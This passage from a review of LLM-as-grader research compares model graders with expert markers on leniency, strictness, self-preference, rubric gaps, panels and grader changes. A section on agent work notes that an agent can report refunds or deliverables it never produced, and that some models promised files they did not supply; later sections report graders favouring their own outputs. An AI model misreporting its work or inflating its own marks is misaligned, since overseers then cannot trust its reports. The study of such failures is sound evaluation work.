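| Patwardhan and colleagues | Agreement on which deliverable is better | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Kappa on single criteria | 0.912 | About 0.58, from macro-F1 |
| Luan and colleagues | Kappa on single criteria | 0.622 | 0.694 |
| Patel and colleagues | Scores within ten points | 46.7% | 40% |

In the two studies that report marks on single criteria, the graders' kappas differ by about 0.11 and the experts' by 0.29. So whether a grader "matches experts" depends at least as much on how well the experts agree with each other as on the grader.

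### Work done and work reported

Besides writing documents, agents run commands, change records and send messages. A grader may have to decide whether an agent took these actions or only reported taking them.

Suppose an agent has to refund 40 customers. In its closing message, it says that all 40 have their money and attaches a spreadsheet of the refunds. Neither the message nor the spreadsheet is good evidence, since the agent could have written both without refunding anyone. The action log records each command and the system's reply, so it shows whether the agent issued 40 refunds and whether the payment system accepted them. The customers' accounts are even better evidence, and a program can check them without a model grader.

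Patwardhan and colleagues found that, even on ordinary office tasks, Gemini and Grok often promised a deliverable and failed to provide it. A grader that read only the closing message could pass a response with no deliverable. A program can easily check that the promised file exists and opens before grading begins.

The grader has to look at the file as a person would, because extracting the text from a slide doesn't reveal that half of it runs off the page. The same step improved GPT-5's own documents. When OpenAI told the model to convert them to images and inspect them before submitting, the share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%. Black squares disappeared from its PDFs, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.

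In the same set of experiments, a GPT-5 grader chose the best of four submissions. This is a reasonable way to improve an agent's work, but evaluators shouldn't mark the result with the same grader. The grader is more likely to pick a submission it overrates, so the score would be too high. Having humans mark the chosen submission avoids this problem.

Action logs can be too long for a grader to read at once, in which case the software has to select parts of them, as it does with PaperBench's files. Selection is riskier when the grader must establish that an agent never did something, such as check its figures, because that requires the whole log, while a single line can prove that it did.

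Logs also mix the output of commands with the agent's own comments. The words "all tests passed" are good evidence only if the test software printed them, so a grader needs to know where each line came from.

o3-mini's F1 of 0.82 on PaperBench's execution criteria gives some idea of how well graders read logs. But each log comes from one run of a finished script. A record of an agent's own work over several hours, with its failed attempts and changes of plan, is likely to be harder to follow.

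GDPval provides little evidence about grading logs, because its experts compare finished deliverables and its tasks exclude work that requires proprietary software or communication between people. In such work, much of what the agent does may not appear in the files it hands over.

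## What kinds of mistakes do model graders make that experts do not?

When a model grader disagrees with an expert, it may be too generous or too harsh, lack knowledge of the subject, be swayed by a long answer, or favour answers it wrote itself. It may also be applying a faulty rubric correctly. These causes need different remedies, and a single agreement figure doesn't show which one is responsible. In some of the studies below, the human markers were not experts in the subject, so those studies are weaker evidence about expert judgment.

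### Leniency

Santos and colleagues report that their exam grader's most common error was a false pass. They compared its marks with those of two human reviewers, whose qualifications they don't state. They give no counts of either kind of error, and their agreement figures are hard to square with the claim. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement for each pair of markers:

$$P_e = \frac{P_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa}$$

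This grader was probably stricter than both reviewers. Chance agreement between two markers depends only on how often each passes a criterion, so the figures for the three pairs of markers narrow the pass rates to two possibilities. Either the grader passed about 74% of the criteria and the reviewers 84% and 79%, or the grader passed about 26% and the reviewers 16% and 21%. The grader is more lenient only in the second case, which is unlikely unless the 11 sampled questions were extremely hard, because the five models in the sample would have met about a fifth of the criteria, while the average score on the full benchmark was about eight out of ten.

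Clearer evidence of leniency comes from a chatbot that explains a university's rules on postponing exams. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 and three human raters scored the chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4's average score for correctness was 0.20 higher than the humans' average of 1.24. The difference was only 0.035 when they scored whether the policy documents supported the answer. The human raters also agreed with each other less on correctness, often splitting between 1 and 2, so GPT-5.4 may have chosen the higher score for partly correct answers.

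In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians independently judged whether 50 responses expressed appropriate uncertainty when important facts were missing. All four model graders were more lenient than the stricter clinician. This is only limited evidence that the graders were too lenient, because the clinicians agreed only moderately with each other (kappa = 0.47), and a grader halfway between them would also be more lenient than the stricter one.

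### Strictness

Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, had GPT-4o mark its own answers to questions about South Korean fire-safety regulations. The questions came from the public, and the reference answers were the National Fire Agency's official replies. Two of the paper's authors, who had no specialised legal training, marked the same answers with the official reply and the relevant regulations in front of them. The agreement between these two markers was 0.88, measured by kappa.

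| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The model grader wrongly failed 15% of the answers that the human markers accepted and wrongly passed 3% of those they rejected. GPT-4o therefore scored 62% with the model grader and 72% with the human markers.

The prompt probably explains part of this. Its instruction is to return a 1 if the answer is factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", and a 0 otherwise. The second condition makes the official reply the standard for completeness. Chae and colleagues found that the grader failed some answers for giving less detail than the official reply and others for giving more.

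Other instructions have similar effects. A criterion with several parts is harder to meet if the grader must find every part in the answer. A grader that only has to check whether an answer mentions something may accept a passing reference. PaperBench's rule that missing files count as the agent's failure can also make its grader stricter. Some developers make strictness an explicit setting. For example, the grading procedure in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) has a "baseline" and a "liberal" version of the prompt.

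The same model can grade accurately on one task and poorly on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared graders with physicians on five clinical tasks. On emergency-room cases, Claude agreed with the physicians' scores 91% of the time, and physicians agreed with each other 88% of the time. On a set of landmark diagnostic cases, physicians agreed with each other 67% of the time and Gemini agreed with them 68% of the time, but Claude and GPT-5 did so only 28% to 30% of the time. An evaluator therefore can't measure a grader's strictness once and apply the same correction to every benchmark.

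Experts differ in strictness too, especially where they have no shared standard. In *IndoNutriQA* (Fatyanosa, Erliana and colleagues, 2026), a registered dietitian and two nutritionists scored answers about hospital patients' diets on a 1-to-5 scale. Their average scores for clinical safety differed by up to 1.72 points.

### Missing specialist knowledge

In the best-known study of what graders miss, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answered each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists then chose the better answer in their own field and gave their reasons. GPT-4, the grader, did the same without a rubric or a reference answer. Both the experts and GPT-4 saw the answers in random order.

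| Who agreed on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two experts | 75% | 72% |
| Grader and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Grader told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Grader and lay users | 80% | 80% |

Without the instruction to act as an expert, the grader scored about halfway between chance (50%) and the experts' level. It agreed most with the lay users, ten people per field recruited online. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train models largely on lay people's preferences.

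The grader's figures may each be based on only 25 questions, since all of them are multiples of 4%. If so, the gain from telling the grader to act as an expert was a single question in each field, and the 64% has a margin of error of about 19 points.

The dietitians rejected answers with outdated or misleading claims, such as that carbohydrates by themselves raise the risk of a disease. One psychologist called an answer "harmful" because it gave the user a probable diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. The grader often missed such problems and seldom flagged important omissions. Its explanations mostly repeated details from the question or the answer, while the experts drew on what they knew from practice.

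GPT-4 is now an old model, and none of the newer studies reuses these questions. The closest in design is *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), in which clinical specialists and three recent models made the same head-to-head comparisons of answers from AI systems. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but not about how the others ranked. Kendall's tau between each model's ranking and the specialists' was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. The models also reported larger differences between answers than the specialists did. So newer models can still be poor substitutes for specialists when they have to decide for themselves what makes an answer good, though a lack of knowledge may not be the only reason.

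Graders do much better when experts have written the criteria. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026), three graders matched an expert on 92.8% to 94.6% of 552 criteria. The paper reports only raw agreement, so some of the matches may be due to chance. On *PRBench*, the better graders agreed with professionals about as well as the professionals agreed with each other, as measured by kappa, which corrects for chance. The rubrics therefore probably account for part of the improvement since 2024, because an expert who writes a criterion supplies knowledge that the grader lacks.

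In mental health, newer graders seem to agree with experts more than lay people do. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) scored chatbots' emotional-support replies on three qualities it calls soothe, reframe and endorse. Two graders, Qwen and Claude, had kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 with the average of two clinically trained experts, compared with 0.41 to 0.53 for lay users. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.80 for soothe but only 0.40 for endorse. The paper warns that agreement with an average doesn't show that the graders were better than a single expert.

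In dietetics, Fatyanosa and colleagues found their grader comparable to human raters on factual accuracy and completeness, but it missed unsupported statements that the raters caught. They also call it unreliable on clinical safety. However, the two raters they used as a reference agreed on safety little more than chance would predict (kappa was 0.16, compared with 0.78 on factual accuracy), so there was hardly an expert standard of safety for the grader to match.

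### Length, tone and formatting

In the 2024 study, the grader and the experts judged clarity differently. The grader's explanations mentioned detail and comprehensiveness more than anything else, and it often rated more detailed answers as clearer. The experts wanted simple language and a sensible order. One psychologist preferred a short reply because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and too much information could cause needless worry.

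The experts didn't always prefer the shorter answer. A dietitian chose a longer one that explained why each food was on the list, because the client could then learn to make his own choices. The grader could not reliably distinguish useful detail from unnecessary detail. Length causes a different problem when the grader uses a rubric, because a long answer gains points by meeting more criteria. Evaluators sometimes adjust medical scores for length to correct for this.

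Szymanski and colleagues found that both the experts and the grader favoured answers with an encouraging tone, so this preference isn't peculiar to models. In mental health it may not be a mistake, because a discouraging reply can put someone off treatment. Leniency towards confident language is more worrying. The graders in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* accepted more responses as appropriately uncertain than the clinicians did, which suggests that they penalised unwarranted confidence less.

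Neither study rewrote the same content in a different tone or layout, so they can't show how much style alone changes a mark. To measure that, evaluators could ask a model grader and an expert to mark two versions of the same answer that differ only in style. The expert's marks are needed for comparison because people respond to presentation too, as GDPval's professionals did.

### Self-preference

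A grader that gives its own work the highest score isn't necessarily biased, since its work may be the best. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, separate the two by looking only at criteria that the work actually fails. For each grader they calculate

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{false-pass rate on its own work}}{\text{average false-pass rate on unrelated models' work}}$$

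where "unrelated" excludes other models from the grader's family. A grader that wrongly passes 30% of failed criteria no matter who wrote the work is lenient, but its ratio is 1. One that wrongly passes 12% of them in its own work and 8% in other models' work has a ratio of 1.5.

This requires knowing which criteria the work fails, so Pombal and colleagues used programming problems and treated each unit test as a criterion. The graders predicted whether the code would pass each test, and running the code showed whether they were right. Eight of the 12 graders had ratios clearly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8 and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 marked 97% of the tests correctly, so its ratio probably compares a low false-pass rate on its own code with a far lower one on other models' code.

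Ratios above 1 could also arise because a strong model's code tends to fail only on obscure cases, which any grader might miss. To check this, Pombal and colleagues divided the work into four groups by how accurately all 12 graders had marked it and recalculated the ratios within each group. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the ratios would fall to about 1. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the groups and was zero in the easiest. The ratio for GPT-OSS-120B fell from 6.0 overall to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty explains some of its apparent bias.

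Pombal and colleagues had no correct marks for HealthBench, so they compared graders with the majority vote of five models. The table shows how many points out of 100 each of two graders added to each model's score relative to that vote, after subtracting the grader's average leniency.

| Grader | Points added to GPT-5 | Points added to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
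| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

GPT-5 gains 2.6 points on Claude when GPT-5 is the grader and 0.4 when Claude is. The choice of grader thus changes the gap between the models by about 2 points, enough to reverse a close ranking. Self-preference was more likely on criteria that deduct points than on those that add them, and on criteria about communication or emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. However, the five models are not physicians, and physicians might have sided with GPT-5 on some of the disputed marks.

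Studies that compare graders with physicians disagree about whether graders favor their own answers. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* tested three leading models on four of its tasks and found no systematic self-preference. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* found strong self-preference in GPT-5.5, particularly on accuracy and clinical usefulness, and attributes the model's negative correlation with the specialists to it. The grading format may explain some of the difference, because GPT-5.5 was choosing between two answers, and Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference in pairwise comparisons than in criterion-by-criterion grading. GDPval's grader, which agreed less with experts when judging OpenAI's stronger models, also makes pairwise comparisons.

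Self-preference can also be too weak to matter. GPT-4o marked its own answers about fire safety much more strictly than human markers did. Step-by-step reasoning doesn't seem to remove the bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found it in reasoning models too, and Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort didn't reduce it on a test of following instructions. Researchers may similarly prefer their own approach when they review work on a question they study.

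### Gaps in the rubric

A rubric contains only what its author thought of. An answer loses no points for a serious error that no criterion mentions, and it may get no credit for solving the problem in a way the author didn't expect.

*RubricBench* (2026), which compares human-written and model-written rubrics, includes a task that asks for a converter that cannot be built to work in every case. The human rubric requires the response to admit this, while the model's rubric checks for things like particular software libraries. One response supplied a partial converter and claimed that it handled all cases. A grader using the human rubric would fail it for that claim, but a grader using the model's rubric would have no criterion for penalizing the claim, even if it knew the claim was false. Across the study, model-written rubrics missed nearly half of the critical requirements, although those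 from some models averaged more than 13 criteria each.

The fire-safety benchmark has an example of the opposite problem. Someone asked whether any part of an open-air vehicle ramp could do without fire detectors. The official reply named one exemption that might apply, for places where outside air flows through and a detector can't work properly, and advised asking the local fire station. GPT-4o listed eight exemptions from the technical standard, including the right one. The human markers accepted this answer, but the grader rejected it, probably because it was a list and didn't advise asking the fire station. Chae and colleagues count this as a false fail. A fire-safety officer might also have rejected the answer, though, because many of the exemptions, such as those for bathrooms and places with corrosive gas, have little to do with ramps.

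The human markers could also follow the official reply too closely. The official reply to a question about inspections on military bases was to ask the defence ministry. GPT-4o suggested asking the fire service, and the humans marked this wrong, although the paper's commentary calls the advice "procedurally sound".

Drawing criteria from an expert's answer can make the problem worse. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a system for writing rubrics, had a model compare responses with an expert's answer and turn the differences into new criteria. These criteria tended to require the expert's particular choices. The expert's answer may also be wrong, and a grader that relies on it could then fail a correct answer. The three raters in *IndoNutriQA* questioned five of the 50 reference answers they checked, including one in which the shares of protein, fat and carbohydrate didn't add up to 100%.

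A rubric can also list the right criteria but not their relative importance. Suppose the criteria are safety and brevity, and one answer is safer while the other is shorter. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that either answer can win, depending on the weights, and that a grader will choose one without revealing the trade-off. Better reasoning doesn't help, because the information isn't in the rubric. Human markers have to make the same choice. If they happen to choose the same answer as the grader, agreement will be high even though the rubric doesn't support the verdict. Fixed points for each criterion prevent this, but only if somebody has chosen the points carefully.

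A validation set marked with the same rubric won't reveal most of these gaps, so evaluators have to check the rubric itself. For *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, two people reviewed each sampled task and asked whether the rubric matched the skill being tested and covered the main conditions for success, and whether the grader could see the evidence it needed. Such a review can still miss solutions that nobody has thought of. To find them, an expert has to read some answers without the rubric and compare their own verdict with the score.

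## Which grader designs agree best with experts?

Evaluators who build a model grader have to decide which model to use, how to present the rubric, and whether to mark the work more than once. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND compared five ways of presenting the rubric. The simplest came closest to the experts' scores in most of their tests.

### RAND's five methods

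All five methods start from a rubric that experts wrote or used, and all end in a score on a scale.

- Single rubric: one prompt contains the instructions, the task, the answer and the rubric, and the grader returns one score.
- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric, adding decision rules, worked examples and an expert persona. For school essays the persona was "Dr. Elena Vargas", a writing specialist with ten years' experience.
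- List of items: the grader checks one item of the rubric per call and gives it a 0 or 1, and the software adds up the points.
- Criteria decomposition: OpenAI's o4-mini breaks the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, each with its own scale. An algorithm then looks for the weights that give the smallest error on 85 synthetic answers.
- Prompt optimization: DSPy, a software library, tries variants of the prompt and keeps the one that does best on synthetic answers.

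GPT-4.1 wrote each synthetic answer to earn a particular score, and o4-mini marked it. The software kept the answer if o4-mini's score matched the intended one and the text wasn't too similar to others in the set.

Dev and colleagues tested the methods with five graders (Claude 3.5 Haiku and both the full and mini versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o) on four datasets that experts had marked. PERSUADE has 235 school essays scored from 1 to 6. HarmBench has 596 responses to harmful requests. Three people had voted on whether each response complied, and RAND summed their votes into a score from 0 to 3. BioTAQ has 48 answers to specialized biology questions, which three biologists with doctorates had marked against checklists of 1 to 22 items. TwistDNA has 70 logs of AI agents trying to order a DNA sequence from a supplier, each scored from 0 to 6 by one biologist.

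The table gives the normalized mean absolute error for GPT-4.1, with two comparisons in the last rows. This is the mean absolute error divided by the length of the scale, so an error of one point on HarmBench's scale counts as 0.33. A dash means that RAND reports no result.

| Method | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
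| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items | — | — | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | — | — |
| Prompt optimization | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |
| Weaker baseline grader, single rubric | 0.286 | 0.346 | — | 0.129 |
| Non-expert people | 0.159 | — | 0.187 | — |

The single rubric had the lowest error in 14 of the 20 combinations of five graders and four datasets, and tied for lowest in one more. On PERSUADE and BioTAQ, though, most of GPT-4.1's results were too close to distinguish the methods.

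In RAND's headline result, the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders that also used a single rubric but were weaker models. The baselines were GPT-4.1 nano on TwistDNA and Prometheus, an open model trained specially for grading, on HarmBench. The reduction therefore shows the benefit of a better model, and doesn't show that the single rubric is better than the other four methods. Dev and colleagues didn't run significance tests between the methods.

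Some of the more complicated methods may also have failed for technical reasons. With prompt optimization on TwistDNA, four of the five graders had an error of exactly 0.188, which is what they would get by giving every log the same score. With metaprompting on HarmBench, four graders had errors of 0.436 or 0.437. The optimized essay prompt that RAND published asks for a score from 1 to 4, although the experts used 1 to 6, so an essay that deserved a 6 could get at most a 4. Dev and colleagues think that prompt optimization overfitted to the synthetic answers. Overfitting may be part of the cause, but a faulty prompt or faulty software would explain these results at least as well. GPT-4.1's error of 0.469 on HarmBench with an optimized prompt is an outlier, since the other four graders had errors of 0.116 to 0.153.

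### What the RAND results cover

The human graders in the RAND study were not experts. Three administrative assistants marked 47 essays each, and three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology marked all 48 BioTAQ answers. The research assistants' error on BioTAQ was 0.187, compared with 0.120 for GPT-4.1. In the strictest test, which controls for differences between graders, that gap shrank to 1.5 percentage points and was not statistically significant. On the essays, GPT-4.1 led by 3 points in the same test, which was statistically significant.

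Dev and colleagues therefore recommend using model graders to replace or supplement non-expert graders, and urge benchmark developers to validate a grader against experts before relying on it. They don't report how far a single biologist's scores were from the average of the three, so the 0.120 figure isn't enough to tell whether GPT-4.1 grades BioTAQ as well as a biologist does.

All the BioTAQ answers came from Mistral-7B, a small, weak model, and the error could be larger on answers with subtler mistakes. RAND also left out reasoning models as graders because they cost more, take longer and give less reproducible results. All five graders are now old, and four are from OpenAI.

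### Why other benchmarks mark one criterion at a time

HealthBench and PaperBench send the grader one criterion per call, which seems to go against RAND's advice. The main difference is who wrote the criteria. Physicians wrote HealthBench's, and researchers wrote PaperBench's with the papers' authors. A model generated RAND's decomposed criteria, which replaced a rubric that experts had used.

The method can go wrong, as it did with the essay criteria. One criterion requires evidence "from source texts". The original rubric has no such requirement, and RAND told its human markers that the essays didn't need to refer to any outside text. The algorithm also gave structure and coherence 49% of the total weight and the use of evidence only 15%. RAND's human review left the criteria and weights unchanged. With GPT-4.1 mini as the grader, the method had an error of about 0.09 on synthetic essays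 but 0.142 on real ones.

On HarmBench, where decomposition more than doubled GPT-4.1's error, averaging may have added to the error. If all three people agreed about a response, its human score is 0 or 3, but a weighted average of nine subscores will seldom be at either end of the scale.

RAND's list-of-items method is much closer to HealthBench and PaperBench, because it keeps the experts' items and just marks each one separately. On BioTAQ, it helped the three smaller graders, with Claude 3.5 Haiku's error, for example, falling from 0.263 to 0.155. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly worse, but by less than the margin of error. On TwistDNA, all five graders did worse. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria in one prompt, while larger ones can handle them together.

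RAND also found that the single-call method's error fell as BioTAQ's checklists got longer, although very few questions had more than 16 items. PaperBench's rubrics average 416 criteria, so RAND's results can't show that a single call would work on them.

Model-written criteria can still be better than none. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes a language model built for a company's own use, a DeepSeek grader chose the better of two answers. Without criteria, its kappa with experts was 0.49 on content generation. When it first marked each answer against generated criteria and then gave an overall verdict, kappa rose to 0.79. On summarization, showing the grader a generated checklist raised kappa from 0.61 to 0.68. RAND's graders already had a good rubric, so model-written criteria had less room to improve their agreement with experts and more room to reduce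 it.

*Rubricon* scored eight models' answers to each task with both generated and expert rubrics and compared the rankings. Of the six generation methods tested, its own agreed most closely with the expert rubrics, but the average rank correlation across four benchmarks was only 0.428. Rankings of eight answers are noisy, but a correlation this low suggests that the two kinds of rubric often reward different things.

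Rewriting an unclear rubric doesn't reliably help either. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), five graders from three companies marked work criterion by criterion, and an editor model rewrote the criteria they disagreed about most. The rewrites could make the graders agree more with each other, but made no detectable difference to their agreement with experts (the change in Kendall's tau was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On HealthBench's validation data, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the study's preregistered criteria.

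The effect of detailed instructions can also depend on the criterion being graded. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of long answers to clinical questions, found that detailed instructions helped GPT-4o agree with experts on correctness, but shorter ones worked better for relevance.

Agreement also depends on how many marks the grader can choose from. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), Qwen 2.5-72B marked school students' answers to science questions. Its kappa with the reference marks was 0.51 when it chose between correct and incorrect, and 0.34 when it chose among five categories. Adding a partial-credit mark also lowered agreement in *ResearchRubrics*. More categories make exact matches harder for people too, so the drop isn't entirely due to worse grading.

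### Why a repeatable grader can still be wrong

Before using a grader to compare rubrics, *Rubricon* checked four candidates against more than 3,400 of the ProfBench specialists' marks. Each candidate used two prompts, one from *Rubricon* and one from ProfBench. The table shows their kappa with the specialists.

| Grader | Rubricon's prompt | ProfBench's prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.581 | 0.549 |
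| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.580 | 0.582 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.560 | 0.556 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.556 | 0.533 |

Model and prompt made little difference. The team picked GPT-5 mini, partly because it is cheap. None of the four agreed with the specialists nearly as closely as the specialists agreed with each other (0.912), and none did clearly better than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had in ProfBench's own validation. Newer models therefore don't seem to have closed the gap, although the two checks may not cover the same criteria.

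Faults in the rubrics could be one reason ProfBench's graders did worst in chemistry. Rubricon's main experiments leave out ProfBench's chemistry tasks because its team found vague criteria and inconsistent demands for numerical precision in them.

The team also had non-experts mark 367 of the criteria again. Their kappa with the specialists was 0.281, compared with 0.455 for GPT-5 mini on the same criteria. As in the RAND study, the model did better than people without training in the field. The specialists' agreement with each other is also known here, and the model did clearly worse than they did.

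Over eight runs, GPT-5 mini's marks agreed on 97.2% of criteria, with an average kappa of 0.943 between runs. This high consistency doesn't show that the marks are correct, because repeating the marking can only reveal errors that change from run to run. A grader that marked every criterion as met, without reading the answer, would have 100% agreement between runs.

The figures give a rough idea of how few of GPT-5 mini's errors change. Together, 97.2% and 0.943 imply a chance agreement of about one half, which means that the grader passes roughly half the criteria. If the specialists do too, a kappa of 0.581 corresponds to

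$$P_o = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.581 \approx 0.79$$

GPT-5 mini disagrees with the specialists on about 21% of marks and with its own earlier marks on about 3%, so most of its disagreements with the specialists must be the same in every run.

### Panels and repeated marking

Evaluators sometimes have the same grader mark an answer several times, or use a panel of different graders, and take the majority vote. If errors were independent, the majority of five votes from a grader that is right 80% of the time would be correct 94% of the time.

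Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested whether graders' errors are independent. They mainly used general preference data, where people had chosen the better of two answers, so their results are only indirect evidence about expert marking. In their model of repeated voting, the chance *q* that a grader gets an item right differs from item to item:

$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

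Here *p* is the grader's overall accuracy and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of its repeated votes. When *ρ* is near 0, every item has about the same chance of being marked correctly, and voting helps. When *ρ* is near 1, the grader marks some items correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time, so more votes change almost nothing.

On LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead graders, *ρ* was between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models and between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models. With *ρ* at 0.7, five votes would raise the 80%-accurate grader to only 80.7%. Predictions that used *ρ* came within 0.8 percentage points (median) of the panels' actual accuracy, while predictions that assumed independent errors were off by 7.8 points.

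The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. If the votes had been independent, adding more would have lowered accuracy, because each was right less than half the time. The small rise therefore mainly shows how little repeated voting changes the result.

Combining different models doesn't fully solve the problem. Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels also did worse than they would have if their members' errors were independent, and Rao and Callison-Burch had earlier found language models repeating each other's mistakes. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, the majority vote of three graders matched the experts' preferred research plan 69.2% of the time (kappa 0.30), about six percentage points below GPT-5-Thinking alone. With only 100 samples, the difference could be chance, but weaker graders can outvote a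 better one. A mixed panel may still help limit self-preference, since each company's model has only one vote.

Yang and colleagues also had two graders debate for up to three rounds. A weak Qwen3 model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points when it debated a much stronger model. But the software recorded "A" as the verdict whenever it couldn't read a first-round answer, and didn't record how often this happened, so the gain may not come from the debate. The debate between Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 also reached only 89.7% accuracy, no better than the 90.0% GLM-5.1 scored alone.

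Repeated marking is more useful for finding uncertain cases. Deng and colleagues ran their grader ten times on each student answer and referred the answer to a human if too few runs agreed. With the loosest rule, the grader kept 98.2% of the answers and marked 77.4% of those correctly. With the strictest, which in effect required all ten runs to agree, it kept 85.6% and marked 81.1% of those correctly. These figures imply that the grader was right on only about half of the answers kept under the loosest rule but referred under the strictest, so disagreement between runs was a good sign of a difficult case. But even when all ten runs agreed, nearly 19% of the marks were wrong.

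### Replacing or freezing a grader

Upgrading a grader model doesn't necessarily bring it closer to human judgment. Yang and colleagues tested three upgrade steps in each of two model families, on three sets of paired answers. Of the 18 comparisons, only two showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple tests. Both were upgrades from the smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to the 4-billion-parameter model. None of the nine MiniMax comparisons showed a significant difference. The newest MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the two answers swapped places, compared with 32% for the smallest Qwen3 model.

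Larger differences in the underlying model can matter a great deal. Dev and colleagues describe Prometheus as the leading grader of its kind when RAND's study began, but its error on HarmBench was more than three times GPT-4.1's. They think this is mainly because Prometheus was built on an older, weaker model.

Replacing a grader can change every score, even when the new grader is no better than the old one. *Rubricon* trained two versions of one small model with different rubrics, saved their answers to HealthBench questions, and had three graders mark those answers against the physicians' criteria.

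| Grader | Version A | Version B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.708 | 0.739 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.648 | 0.675 | 0.027 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.536 | 0.571 | 0.035 |

If an evaluator had marked version A with Claude and later version B with Gemini, the score would have risen by 20 points, whereas using any one of the graders for both versions gives a difference of about 3 points.

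The difference between the versions stayed nearly the same with each grader, but the versions had been trained from the same model and probably write alike. Changing the grader could alter the ranking of less similar models. In *Autorubric*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash marked three research systems on 931 criteria each. The kappa between the two graders was 0.654 on the weakest system and 0.398 on the strongest. Some of that difference may come from how many criteria each system met, but it suggests that the effect of changing the grader is least predictable for the best systems, which are often the ones evaluators most want to compare.

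Evaluators who keep an old grader can compare new scores with published ones, but the grader's mistakes may become more common or harder to notice as the graded models improve. They also need continued access to that exact model, which is easier to ensure with open weights. Replacing the grader may make the marking more accurate, but new scores will no longer be comparable with published ones.

Evaluators who switch graders can measure how much of a change in score comes from the grader by saving every answer and marking the old ones again with the new grader. This requires only model calls, but it doesn't show which grader is right. Experts still have to mark a sample of the answers, including some from the newest models, because a validation set of old answers can't show how well either grader handles new ones.

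## Why does grading become unreliable when the graded model is stronger than the grader?

When a graded model improves and its grader stays the same, grading becomes less reliable for two reasons. First, most of the model's work is now good, so even a modest false-fail rate takes many points off its score, while false passes add almost none. Second, the grader's error rates can rise because the remaining mistakes are harder to find, which usually raises the score. These effects can offset each other, so a strong model's score can be about right even when many of the individual marks are wrong.

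### The same error rates at a higher pass rate

Let *p* be the true pass rate, *a* the share of bad work that the grader wrongly passes, and *b* the share of good work that it wrongly fails. The pass rate it records is

$$r = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

Collot and colleagues' argument for balanced accuracy rests on this formula, rewritten here in terms of the two error rates. The table shows the results when *a* and *b* are both 10%.

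| True pass rate | Recorded pass rate | Share of recorded failures that are the grader's errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 70% | 66% | 21% |
| 90% | 82% | 50% |
| 95% | 86% | 68% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

At a true pass rate of 50%, false passes and false fails cancel out. At 95%, false fails lower the measured pass rate by 9.5 points, while false passes raise it by only half a point. The grader agrees with experts on 90% of marks at every pass rate, so raw agreement doesn't reveal this error.

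Progress at high accuracy therefore looks slower than it is. A model that improves from 90% to 95% accuracy makes half as many mistakes, but its recorded failures fall only from 18% to 14%. Anyone who reads those recorded failures to learn what the model can't do will mostly find good work that the grader marked as failing.

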